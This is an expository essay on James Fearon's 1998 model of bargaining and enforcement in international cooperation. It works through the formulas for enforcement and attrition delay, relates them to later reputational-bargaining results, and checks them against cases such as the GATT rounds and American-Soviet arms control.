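# Fearon on enforcement and distribution problems in international cooperation

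## The two problems, and how an agreement is enforced

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) argued that states that want to cooperate face two problems. They must first settle on one of several possible agreements, then keep one another from cheating on it. The more they value the future, the easier it is to deter cheating, but the more each side can gain by holding out for better terms.

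Fearon aimed his argument at cooperation theory, which political scientists developed in the 1980s. States have no government above them. Unlike a firm that breaks a contract, which may end up in court, a government that breaks a treaty mostly faces whatever other governments choose to do about it. Cooperation theorists asked how governments keep bargains anyway. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) began by distinguishing cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation begins with some conflict of interest, because it requires governments to change clashing policies to suit one another, often after negotiation.

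### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its repeated form

The usual model of such a conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) recounts a version in which the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If one informs and the other stays silent, the informer goes free and the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Whatever the partner does, a suspect does better by informing. Two rational suspects therefore both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. For states, keeping a treaty corresponds to staying silent, and cheating on it corresponds to informing. The enforcement problem is the difficulty of keeping states to a deal when each would gain in the short run by cheating.

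Repetition can change the outcome because a state that expects to deal with the same partner again has to weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the cooperation it may lose later. Conditional retaliation makes that loss predictable. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Fearon's example is a tacit bargain over spy satellites, in which each power leaves the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it shoots. Looking back on his computer tournaments and mathematical analysis of the repeated game, Axelrod (1992) wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* that reciprocity can emerge among egoists and prove stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough". The shadow of the future is the weight that future payoffs carry in present decisions.

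Besides a long shadow of the future, cooperation requires that each side be able to tell cheating from compliance and respond in kind. Oye pointed out that governments often fail at both. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what détente prohibited, and arms makers resist canceling a weapon even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint. The payoffs must also stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Oye thought this condition quite restrictive because events such as a surprise attack change what both sides can do afterwards.

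Some scholars doubted that repetition would help much. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that states can disappear and so must treat the game as finite, and that the stakes are usually too high for them to risk being cheated without a formal agreement. In theory, a known last round prevents cooperation throughout the game, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye responded to this worry by noting that governments generally do not know which round will be the last.

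### Two kinds of issue, or two stages of one negotiation

Cooperation theorists did not think every issue was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stein distinguished problems of collaboration, in which states need monitoring and a way to secure compliance, from problems of coordination, in which they mainly want to avoid a mismatch. Once states have agreed on who broadcasts on which frequency, a state that departs from the plan immediately hurts itself, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Stein classed the American-Soviet SALT arms talks and the International Coffee Agreement as collaboration, and conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, also warned against treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and developed a separate coordination model. Anyone studying a real case would then naturally ask which game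 it resembled.

Fearon argued that governments trying to cooperate on almost any subject face a coordination problem and then an enforcement problem. There are always many ways to write an arms, trade, financial or environmental treaty, and the parties are bound to disagree about some of them. Once they have chosen, most of them will have some reason to cheat. Air traffic guidelines are among the very few agreements he accepted as largely self-enforcing. He thought that sorting issues into one type of problem or the other had done damage. It had started a debate about which problem was more common in world politics, in which Stephen Krasner argued for coordination based on his work on global communications. It had also led many scholars to use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of bargaining, although the game as usually drawn has only one cooperative outcome and so gives the players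 nothing to bargain over.

This is slightly unfair to the earlier writers. Stein knew that states facing a coordination problem may disagree about which outcome they prefer, and he allowed that the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, could be solved by either coordination or collaboration. Snidal offered his two models as complements. Fearon credits a few others with noticing that both problems arise in the same negotiations. He added a single game in which bargaining comes first and enforcement second, so that one can work out how states will bargain given what they expect to happen after they reach a deal.

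Fearon mainly had in mind cases where something creates new gains to share, as when satellites made it possible to verify limits on missiles. States also reopen old bargains, for example by threatening a trade war unless a partner grants better access to its market. Once the trade war has started, he argues, this case has the same structure as the first, because the lack of a deal is hurting both sides and both would gain from one.

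### The distribution problem and the relative-gains problem

The distribution problem, which Fearon calls the bargaining problem, is the difficulty of choosing one agreement from several. He describes it by three features. First, each possible agreement would hold once adopted, and every party prefers each one to no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. Second, the dispute takes time, as the parties trade offers or wait for someone to give way. Third, each party is usually unsure of the least the other would accept, which leaves room for bluffing. A quarrel in which the United States and France each refuse to back down over one French trade concession has all three features.

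This is easily confused with the relative-gains problem, which occupied much of the debate between cooperation theorists and their realist critics. In that problem, a state turns down a deal that would benefit it because it fears that a partner who gains more will later use the added power against it. Fearon reads this as a commitment problem. If the partner could bind itself never to exploit its new strength, the fear would go away and the deal could proceed. Tit-for-tat may not help, because the deal shifts future power, and the weaker state may have lost the means to retaliate by the time the stronger one exploits it. Oye had the same weakness in mind when he required payoffs to be stable from round to round.

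Fearon adds a condition that he thought advocates of the relative-gains argument had neglected. The states must also be unable to divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative power. If they could, the fear would have no basis. They might fail to find such a division because they cannot agree on terms, in which case the relative-gains problem depends on a distribution problem. They might also fail because both dislike risk and cannot predict who will gain more. A government that fights for a larger share because it wants its high-technology firms to prosper is bargaining over distribution. Its behaviour is evidence of a relative-gains problem only if its leaders fear that the partner will use the advantage to make military threats or practise economic extortion.

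### The enforcement phase

Fearon's model has two states. A deal is a number z between 0 and 1. While both comply, state 1 receives z each year and state 2 receives 1−z, so state 1 prefers a higher z and state 2 a lower one. For example, z could represent how far state 2 opens its market to state 1's products. A state that cheats while the other complies receives a, which is larger than 1, and the state it cheats loses b. If both cheat, state 1 loses c1 and state 2 loses c2, which are their costs of noncooperation. Fearon treats the state with the lower cost as more powerful because it has less to lose from having no agreement.

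This example uses illustrative values that are not Fearon's: a = 10, b = 11, c1 = c2 = 1, and a deal that gives state 1 a share of 0.7 and state 2 a share of 0.3. Each cell lists state 1's yearly payoff first.

| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | z, 1−z (0.7, 0.3) | −b, a (−11, 10) |
| **State 1 cheats** | a, −b (10, −11) | −c1, −c2 (−1, −1) |

Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does. If the other complies, cheating yields 10, which is more than any share of the deal, and if the other cheats, cheating limits the loss to 1 instead of 11. Yet both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Fearon has the states play indefinitely in continuous time.

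The model also includes a discount rate r and a detection lag Δ. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which states mark down future payoffs, either because they are impatient or because they doubt the deal will last. A low r means a long shadow of the future. The detection lag is the time between a violation and the other side's response. With no lag, a cheater would gain nothing before retaliation began, so there would be no enforcement problem. Fearon assumes the most severe retaliation, in which both states cheat forever once either observes any cheating.

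Suppose state 1 complies for good. It receives z every year, and the present value of that stream is z/r. At a discount rate of 10 percent, then, a payment of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Now suppose it cheats. It collects a for as long as the lag lasts and loses c1 a year from then on, and the present value of the two stretches together is

(1/r) × [a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1·e^(−rΔ)]

where e^(−rΔ) is what a payoff due after the lag is worth today. State 1 complies if z/r is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by r and collecting terms turns the requirement into e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a−z)/(a+c1), and taking logarithms gives rΔ ≤ ln[(a+c1)/(a−z)]. The calculation for state 2 is the same with 1−z in place of z and c2 in place of c1. A deal needs both states, so the tighter of the two limits decides:

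**rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a+c1)/(a−z)], ln[(a+c2)/(a−1+z)] }**

The fraction for state 1 can be rewritten as 1 + (z+c1)/(a−z). The numerator, z+c1, is what state 1 loses each year once cooperation has collapsed, which is its share of the deal plus the cost of noncooperation. The denominator, a−z, is the extra it earns each year while its cheating goes unanswered. A state is therefore more reliable when its cost of noncooperation is higher or its gain from cheating is smaller. On the left-hand side, r and Δ appear only as a product, so halving the detection lag helps enforcement exactly as much as halving the discount rate. The loss b does not appear because a state deciding whether to cheat compares what it gets from cheating with what it gets while both comply, and it is not the victim in either case.

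In the example, state 2 can tolerate less delay than state 1 in detecting and answering violations. It would lose 1.3 a year if cooperation ended and gain an extra 9.7 a year by cheating, so it complies only if r times the lag is at most ln(11/9.7), or about 0.126. The longest lag it can tolerate is therefore about 1.26 years at r = 0.10 and 0.63 years at r = 0.20. If violations take a year to discover and answer, the deal holds at the lower rate and fails at the higher one. With that one-year lag, compliance is worth 3.0 to state 2 and cheating about 0.5 at r = 0.10, while at r = 0.20 compliance is worth 1.5 and cheating about 5.0.

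State 1, with the larger share, could tolerate a lag of 1.68 years at r = 0.10, but that doesn't help if state 2 cheats. With an even split, each state could tolerate about 1.47 years. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states because the side with the worse terms has less to lose.

By the same arithmetic, the range of workable deals grows with the shadow of the future. With the lag kept at one year, a deal at r = 0.14 holds only if the poorer side gets at least 0.44, which is close to an even split. That minimum share falls to 0.24 at r = 0.12 and to about 0.05 at r = 0.10.

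These figures are on the generous side because they assume the harshest punishment available, permanent mutual cheating. In this game, a state that keeps cheating can always get at least −c a year, whatever the other state does. A milder punishment that let the cheater back in would shorten the tolerable lag. Real governments might well prefer one, since punishing forever hurts the punisher too. Fearon chose the severe rule for convenience and reports that none of his substantive results depends critically on it.

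### When there is something to bargain over

The states first have to pick a deal. For simplicity, Fearon supposes that only two are feasible, one that state 1 prefers and one that state 2 prefers. In the example, these are the 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7 splits, with a detection lag of one year. How the states bargain depends on which of the two deals they expect to be enforceable.

At r = 0.20 neither is. Both states foresee that any agreement would collapse, so they have no reason to negotiate seriously. A state might refuse for ever, or it might sign whatever the other side wants with no intention of keeping to it. (Serious talks therefore tend to take place where the parties already think enforcement feasible, a selection effect that colours the historical evidence.)

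Sometimes only one deal would hold. Suppose r is again 0.10, but state 2 is more powerful, with a cost of noncooperation of 0.5 instead of 1. Under the deal that favours state 1, state 2 now tolerates a lag of only about 0.79 years, so the deal fails. Under the deal that favours state 2, it tolerates about 1.21 years, and the deal holds. State 1 gains nothing by insisting on terms that state 2 would soon break, so it concedes at once, as long as the two avoid needless delay. State 2's greater power settles the matter without a contest because it makes state 1's preferred deal unworkable.

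With both costs back at 1 and r still at 0.10, both deals would hold, so neither state can dismiss the other's proposal as unworkable. If state 2 gives way, state 1 is better off by 0.4 a year for as long as the agreement lasts, and state 2 gains the same amount if state 1 gives way. Each loses 1 a year until one of them concedes.

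## Why a longer shadow of the future delays agreement

Fearon treats this standoff as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give in cedes the prize. State 1's preferred deal is x and state 2's is y, with x greater than y. Each state chooses how long to hold out if the other does not give in first. The first to give in accepts the deal it likes less, and the enforcement phase begins. The prize has a present value of (x−y)/r, which is 4 in the example, where x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and r = 0.10.

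### How long the states hold out

A state that knew its rival's quitting date would either concede at once or wait until just after that date. A standoff can therefore last only if neither state can predict the other. In the equilibria with delay, each state knows the odds that the other will quit at any moment, and those odds leave it exactly indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own.)

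Take state 1. If it waits one more instant, dt, it forgoes the y it could have had by conceding and also bears its cost of noncooperation, so waiting costs it (y+c1)dt. Against that, state 2 may give way during the instant. Write λ2 for the yearly rate at which state 2 concedes. The chance of a concession within the instant is then λ2·dt, and a concession would bring state 1 the prize. Indifference requires

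λ2 × (x−y)/r = y + c1

State 2's calculation has the same form, except that its worse deal pays 1−x. Solving the two equations gives the concession rates:

**State 1: r(1−x+c2)/(x−y)**

**State 2: r(y+c1)/(x−y)**

Neither rate changes as the standoff goes on. A concession by either state ends the talks, so the two rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. If the states do not settle at the very start, the expected delay is

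**(x−y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x−y)])**

With both costs at 1 and r at 0.10, each state in the example concedes at a rate of 0.325 a year, which is a chance of a little under 3 percent in any month. The average delay is about 1.5 years. At r = 0.05, the concession rates are half as high and the average delay is about 3.1 years. With the one-year detection lag used earlier, both deals become enforceable once r falls to about 0.126. The average delay is already 1.2 years at that point, and it grows as the states become more patient.

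Fearon gives two reasons for this result. A patient state values the better deal more, and it sees little advantage in conceding today rather than tomorrow. In his formula, though, the cost of waiting another year is y+c1, which does not depend on r, so r affects delay only by changing the value of the prize. When r halves, the prize doubles while the yearly cost of holding out for it stays the same. Each state would then hold out forever unless its rival became half as likely to concede.

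A smaller gap between the two deals shortens the delay for the same reason. If the choice were between 0.55/0.45 and 0.45/0.55, each state would have less to gain by holding out, and the average delay at r = 0.10 would be about four months.

Fearon's own illustration has higher stakes on both sides. Each deal gives one state everything (x = 1) and the other nothing (y = 0), and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. Compared with no agreement, the winner gains 6 a year and the loser gains 5, so winning is worth only 20 percent more than losing. At r = 0.10, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time.

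That figure comes from the least efficient equilibrium of the game. In the others, one state concedes at the start with some probability, and the contest follows only if it does not. Only one state can have this chance of conceding at the start, because if both did, each would do better to wait a moment and see whether the other conceded. At the extreme, state 2 is sure that state 1 will never concede, so it concedes immediately at any discount rate. The model does not determine which equilibrium two real governments would play. Fearon therefore predicts that a long shadow of the future will produce costly standoffs in some cases and quick agreement in others.

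Fearon extends the argument to deals that are useful for only a limited time. Central bankers who agree to prop up a currency will succeed or fail fairly soon, while the rules of a trade regime may bind for decades. The sooner the gains run out, the less sense it makes to spend time bargaining over them. If the gains in the example vanished after five years, the prize at the outset would fall from 4 to about 1.6, and by the same method the average delay would drop to roughly half a year. A fixed end date also brings back the last-round problem, which Fearon sets aside because it is sensitive to small changes in the model.

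### What the delay costs

The formulas have two further consequences, which are derived here and do not appear in Fearon's article. One concerns the amount the states waste. Compared with having no agreement, an immediate deal is worth 1+c1+c2 a year to the two together, which is 3 in the example, or 30 in present value at r = 0.10. But a state that is indifferent between fighting and conceding expects no more from the fight than it would get by conceding at the start. State 1 therefore expects y/r and state 2 expects (1−x)/r. Their sum falls short of what an immediate deal would pay them by (x−y)/r, which is the whole value of the prize. Dividing that loss by the joint gains gives

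**share of joint gains lost = (x−y)/(1+c1+c2)**

The discount rate has cancelled out.

| Discount rate r | Average delay (years) | Joint gains from an immediate deal | Loss from delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 7.7 | 150 | 20 | 13% |

More patient states wait longer, but they also mind waiting less and expect more from the deal once they have it. Judged by the states' own discounting, a long shadow of the future therefore does not make the distribution problem proportionally worse. The extra years still matter to people who suffer without an agreement and are less patient than their governments. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe the same complete waste of the prize in the original war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed in 1974, and call it a rather unsatisfactory feature. A contestant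 in that game would do equally well by always refusing to compete.

State 1's concession rate contains c2 and state 2's contains c1, so each state's behaviour depends on its rival's cost of noncooperation and not on its own. Suppose r is 0.05 and state 2's cost is 0.5 instead of 1, which still leaves both deals enforceable with a one-year lag. State 2 is now more powerful, yet it concedes at a rate of 0.1625 a year against 0.10 for state 1, and so concedes first about 62 percent of the time. This happens because state 1 has the higher cost of noncooperation and will keep waiting only if state 2 is fairly likely to concede soon. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, derives the equivalent result for prizes of unequal value, where the player who values the prize less wins it more often, and calls it paradoxical. The result is hard to believe of governments,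 which is a reason not to use this version of the model to predict who will win.

### When each state's cost is private

Fearon also drops the assumption that the states know each other's costs. In this version, x is 1, y is 0, and each state's cost of noncooperation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. A state knows its own cost but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a state with cost c holds out until

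**t(c) = (1/r) ln[c / (2(c−1))]**

A state with the highest possible cost, 2, quits immediately. At r = 0.10, a state with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 17. The state with the lower cost now always wins, which removes the oddity just described. Delay also now serves a purpose, because the time a state holds out is credible evidence of its power on the issue. Any government can claim to be content without a deal, but only one that loses little by waiting will keep waiting.

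The formula again comes from comparing the cost of holding out for one more instant with the chance that the rival concedes in that instant multiplied by the prize, which here is 1/r. A state should concede when the two are equal. At the start, each state concedes at a rate of 2r. High-cost states concede first, so the longer a rival has lasted, the lower its costs probably are, and the rate falls towards r.

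The article gives the expected time until agreement as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or about 1.08/r, which would be nearly 11 years at r = 0.10. A recalculation gives a much shorter time. The probability that a given state is still holding out at time t is

1 − F(t) = e^(−rt) / (2 − e^(−rt))

Talks continue only while both states hold out, and the probability of that is (1−F)². The average length of the talks is the integral of this quantity over time. Substituting u = e^(−rt),

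∫₀^∞ (1−F)² dt = (1/r) ∫₀¹ u/(2−u)² du = **(1 − ln 2)/r ≈ 0.31/r**

That is about 3 years at a discount rate of r = 0.10. The published figure is the mean of the later of the two planned quitting times, but talks end at the earlier one. Fearon's conclusion about patience still holds after the correction, because both expressions are a constant divided by r, so halving r doubles the delay.

### When the states can offer compromises

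So far the states have had only two deals to choose from, and Fearon says this is probably his most restrictive assumption. He defends it partly by arguing that a new proposal may need the consent of ministries and interest groups at home, which makes it hard for leaders to produce one. But he admits that governments can usually offer to split the difference. In the example, a 0.5/0.5 deal would spare both states a fight that leaves each with an expected 0.3 a year.

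If the states have full information and can propose any split, they should settle at once. In the standard model, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Each player has a discount factor, d1 or d2, which is the present value of receiving 1 a round later. The proposer can work out what the other would get by refusing, so it offers just that much, and the other accepts. The first proposer gets (1−d2)/(1−d1d2). With one offer a year, that is about 52.5 percent if both sides have a discount rate of 0.10, and about 51.2 percent if both have a rate of 0.05. Greater patience changes the division slightly but does not delay agreement.

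Even with full information, the parties in some of these models can take time to agree. Fearon cites work by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which players choose when to make offers and can take some time to settle if they need time to react. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* lets the parties also choose how to treat each other while they disagree, as states do. This makes delay possible, although immediate agreement is still the only equilibrium in some games of this kind.

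The effect is less clear when there is private information, and one well-known result points the opposite way from Fearon's. The economist Ronald Coase considered a government selling land to buyers whose valuations it does not know. If it starts with a high price, it will be tempted to cut the price later for those who did not buy. Buyers foresee the cuts and wait, so the seller has to start low. According to the Coase conjecture, as the loss from waiting for the next offer goes to zero, the parties trade almost immediately. Wolitzky works through a case in which the buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller opens at about 0.24 when a payment one round later is worth 0.9 of a payment now, and at about 0.09 when it is worth 0.99.

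Fearon replies that the conjecture needs fairly narrow conditions. One side must make all the offers, only the other side may have private information, and both must know that a mutually beneficial trade exists. Even then, as Wolitzky notes, the result can fail if some buyers' valuations reach down to the seller's cost and behaviour may depend on the whole history of prices. Negotiations between governments rarely fit these conditions, since both sides make offers and both have private information. Models with those features have many equilibria, so they allow Fearon's result but do not imply it. In some of these equilibria, expected delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero, because tough bargainers wait to prove that they are tough, and they must wait longer to prove it when waiting hurts them less.

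A stronger case for attrition comes from Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, whose early draft Fearon cited. Their bargainers can propose any division, but each has some probability of being stubborn, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. A flexible bargainer can profit by imitating a stubborn one. When both sides can make offers frequently, the game becomes a war of attrition regardless of who may propose when. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain why compromise offers stop being useful. A bargainer that softens its demand shows that it is flexible. Because its rival may still be stubborn, it then gives in to the rival's full demand almost at once, so offering a compromise has nearly the same result as surrendering.

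In Abreu and Gul's model, if bargainer 1 demands α1 and bargainer 2 demands α2, bargainer 2 concedes at the rate r1(1−α2)/(α1+α2−1), where r1 is bargainer 1's discount rate. With both demands at 0.7 and both discount rates at 0.10, each concedes at 0.075 a year, the same rate that Fearon's formulas give when the costs of noncooperation are zero. Abreu and Gul show that the two sides lose a combined total of more than 0.4 of the pie in this symmetric case. As in Fearon's model, if both sides become equally more patient, every concession rate falls in proportion and the delay lengthens. But their model has only one equilibrium when each side has a single stubborn type, so there is no uncertainty about which one the parties will play.

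The published paper also shows that delay generally disappears as the probability of stubbornness falls towards zero at the same rate on both sides, which weakens the support for Fearon. While a bargainer holds out, its reputation for stubbornness grows exponentially at its own concession rate. When both start with very little reputation, convincing the other takes a long time, and the slower side would fall so far behind that it almost always concedes at the start. Suppose bargainer 1 demands 0.6, bargainer 2 demands 0.7, and both discount at 0.10. Bargainer 1 builds its reputation faster because its demand is more modest. The formula in Fanning and Wolitzky implies that bargainer 2 concedes immediately about 68 percent of the time if one in a hundred bargainers on each side is stubborn, 90 percent if one in ten thousand is, and 97 percent if one in a million is.

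The exception is an exact tie between the two sides, as in the symmetric model where Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that delay persists however rare stubbornness becomes. If 0.7 were the only stubborn demand on either side, delay would still waste 0.4 of the pie. Abreu and Gul treat this as a special case because any slight difference between the sides breaks the tie. They show that the waste also shrinks to almost nothing if stubborn types can make a wide enough range of demands.

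So when compromise is possible, attrition of this kind depends on a real chance that the other side cannot move. For governments, that chance may well exceed one in ten thousand. A leader whose legislature will ratify only one version of a treaty behaves much like a stubborn type, and foreign negotiators may struggle to tell such a leader from one who is bluffing. Links between disputes add another reason to stand firm. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one party negotiates with two others at the same time and in public, so giving way to one reveals to the other that it is flexible. Once the talks are under way, this central party never concedes in only one dispute.

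Theorists have also found causes of delay that do not require stubborn types to be common. Wolitzky cites a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which bargainers can leave to look for another partner, and the waste remains even as stubbornness becomes vanishingly rare. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt 2025) models bargainers who cannot keep exact track of how far the talks have progressed. They can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum, which often wins them early concessions, but in some equilibria they turn down offers and the talks drag on. A long negotiation is therefore weak evidence for Fearon's mechanism unless there is also evidence that the parties held out because they expected the deal to last.

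## What negotiations and experiments show

Fearon expects serious talks mostly when governments think they could enforce an agreement. Otherwise, he expects them to discuss how to make monitoring work, sign something vague for political effect, or not negotiate at all. Once serious talks begin, he expects them to stall more over terms than over fears of cheating. He predicts that some will turn into damaging standoffs, especially when governments care a lot about the future, the rival deals are far apart, or delay does less harm.

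### The negotiations that never happen

Fear of cheating can keep serious talks from starting, as it does in the running example at a discount rate of 0.20. Because of this selection effect, a historian who studied only negotiations that took place would miss such cases and might conclude that fear of cheating rarely stops states from cooperating.

Much of the case literature suggests that fear of cheating is not the main obstacle in negotiations. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who studied the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, found little sign that fear of reneging had hampered the talks. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that theorists greatly exaggerated deliberate cheating as an obstacle to treaties. Fearon takes such findings as support for his view that talks stall over terms. He also warns that they cannot show whether enforcement or distribution problems block more cooperation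 overall, since states do not negotiate at all when enforcement problems are worst, and researchers then have no talks to study.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in 1996 about treaties that states do sign. Fearon reports their argument that states make agreements only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce, so good compliance may mean only that governments promised little. The three were answering a school of scholars who inferred from governments' generally good compliance that enforcement matters little.

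This report's extension of the running example shows how this could work. Suppose a deeper deal doubles both the yearly benefits and the gain from cheating, while the cost of noncooperation stays at 1. State 2 receives 0.6 a year instead of 0.3, but could earn 20 instead of 10 by cheating. At r = 0.10, the longest detection lag at which it would still cooperate falls from 1.26 years to about 0.79. If violations take a year to discover and answer, the states can keep the shallow deal but not the deep one.

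Fearon accepts the logic but asks for more evidence. If enforcement problems keep states out of deals that would make them all much better off, their leaders should know it, resent it and look for a way round it. Downs and his co-authors pointed out that American-Soviet arms agreements did little to change either side's arms policies, but they did not show that leaders in Washington or Moscow thought they were missing a better agreement. Fearon proposes following one issue over decades, including the years without serious talks, and asking what leaders believed was stopping them. This would provide better evidence, although leaders who gave up on a deal long ago may have left few complaints in the archives.

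### Trade rounds and their deadlines

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments negotiated trade rules in rounds that lasted for years. Fearon argues that in each of the last three rounds the main obstacle was who would make the concessions needed to finish. The negotiators' self-imposed deadlines did little to bring out anyone's best offer.

The Kennedy Round ended in May 1967, shortly before the US administration's authority from Congress to negotiate was due to expire. The American negotiators put off a final compromise until they were sure they could get nothing more from the other participants, above all the European Economic Community. The others believed that Washington needed the round to succeed and would eventually concede more. That hope faded when the administration did not ask Congress for an extension. Fearon relies on a history by John W. Evans for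 this account.

In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, even congressional deadlines failed to produce an agreement. The United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Talks on agriculture collapsed in Brussels in December 1990, just before the American negotiating authority ran out. The Bush administration won an extension to June 1993, and that date also passed without agreement. Fearon notes that the 1990 deadline may have been less credible than the one in 1967, because the law allowed a two-year extension unless Congress voted against it.

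Both rounds look like wars of attrition, and the contrast between them fits this pattern, because nobody has a reason to concede before a deadline that everyone expects to move. Fearon adds that governments fought so hard over the terms because they expected a GATT agreement to bind them. The cases give less support to this claim. He has no similar trade talks over a short-lived deal to compare them with, and he acknowledges that complex issues and the work of building coalitions at home also slow such negotiations.

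### Arms control from the 1950s to SALT I

Fearon follows one issue over time, American-Soviet arms control. He judges that both governments had a long shadow of the future for most of the Cold War, since neither showed much concern that the other was too impatient or unstable to keep a deal. Monitoring was the more obvious problem. Moscow refused on-site inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will go for the cheese. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that they could not enforce any agreement without inspections. The talks of the 1950s were not serious, especially on the American side, where Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cared more about winning over public opinion.

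The two powers also spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow or how inspectors would carry them out. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could respond by resuming its own tests. President Kennedy regarded the treaty as less than he wanted but better than nothing. The treaty is consistent with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument as well as Fearon's, because the two governments settled for the part of a ban that they could verify.

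Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to count missiles without sending inspectors. In the SALT I talks, which produced agreements in 1972, the hardest disputes were about the number and placement of antiballistic missile systems, which offensive missiles to count, and what levels to allow. Some American senators and military chiefs raised doubts about monitoring, though Fearon suspects that the military often used these doubts to hide its dislike of the terms. Serious bargaining over these weapons came after satellites had made limits on them verifiable, and the two sides then fought over terms, which is good evidence for the selection effect.

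Fearon doubts, however, that monitoring was the main obstacle even in the 1950s. His best evidence is a June 1955 memo in which Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc's economy could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles concluded that America's greater military potential gave it its "maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up for little in return. In the same year he backed Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection. According to Fearon, Dulles saw the plan as a way to deflect pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well.

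Matthew Evangelista, writing in 1990, interpreted the same record differently. He found that most American officials doubted they could verify a treaty, but also believed that an arms build-up would serve the country better. They "preferred the risk of an unconstrained arms race to any conceivable agreement" with Moscow. Political scientists call this Deadlock. If no possible deal is better for both sides than having none, they have nothing to bargain over or enforce.

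Fearon accepts that Deadlock may describe the arms talks taken alone. But he argues that, in the wider Cold War, Eisenhower and Dulles saw the arms race as costly but worth continuing because they expected the Soviet Union to back down first. Evangelista agrees that the two men found the race costly, but he thinks the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not and could block concessions. Fearon replies that the Chiefs had no formal veto over the president, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes have the same effect.

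The disagreement is about whether Washington would have signed a verifiable treaty in 1955 if Moscow had accepted American terms. Dulles's talk of bargaining power suggests that he would have accepted a treaty on some terms, but he was only one official, and the Chiefs may have opposed one on any terms. The memo's argument also depends on how long the Soviet economy could bear the cost of competing. It is good evidence that a leading official hoped to outlast a rival, but it does not show that a longer shadow of the future made him hold out longer.

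### The difficulty of measuring patience

Fearon calls his review of cases a preliminary assessment and says he lacked the space for an extensive test. His boldest claim, that states that discount the future less are more prone to standoffs, is also the hardest to check. A government's discount rate may reflect unstable politics, coming elections, domestic pressure to break the deal, or random events that could make the agreement worthless. Several of these factors can operate at once, and they vary by issue as well as by country. Standoffs also have other causes, so a handful of cases is unlikely to reveal the effect of discounting.

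Fearon therefore uses how long the parties expect an agreement to last as a rough substitute. Governments expect border settlements to last for a very long time, and border disputes often drag on. Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, losing trade, investment and aid as a result. Factions in a civil war also know that a constitution would bind them for a long or indefinite period, and civil wars are often long. By contrast, governments quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets, send peacekeepers or coordinate their public statements during a hostage crisis.

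Fearon makes a slip when he writes that "discount rates are low" if outside shocks will probably end an agreement soon, and that the parties should therefore settle quickly. His argument requires high discount rates, because doubt that a deal will last raises the discount rate, r, and a higher r shortens the predicted delay.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that delay does more harm in some cases than in others. Each week without an agreement does serious harm during a run on a currency or a hostage crisis, while a quarrel over remote islands may do each government little harm from one year to the next. Fearon's formula predicts faster agreement when noncooperation is more harmful, so these cases could differ in the way he describes even if every government had the same discount rate. Civil wars raise a further problem, which he acknowledges. They may continue because nobody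 can trust a settlement, since a faction that gains control of the state may be able to destroy its rivals.

Fearon notes that in statistical studies of labour strikes, war-of-attrition models have tended to fit the evidence better than models in which the parties keep making new offers. This gives some support to his choice of model for the bargaining phase, but not to his prediction about patience between states.

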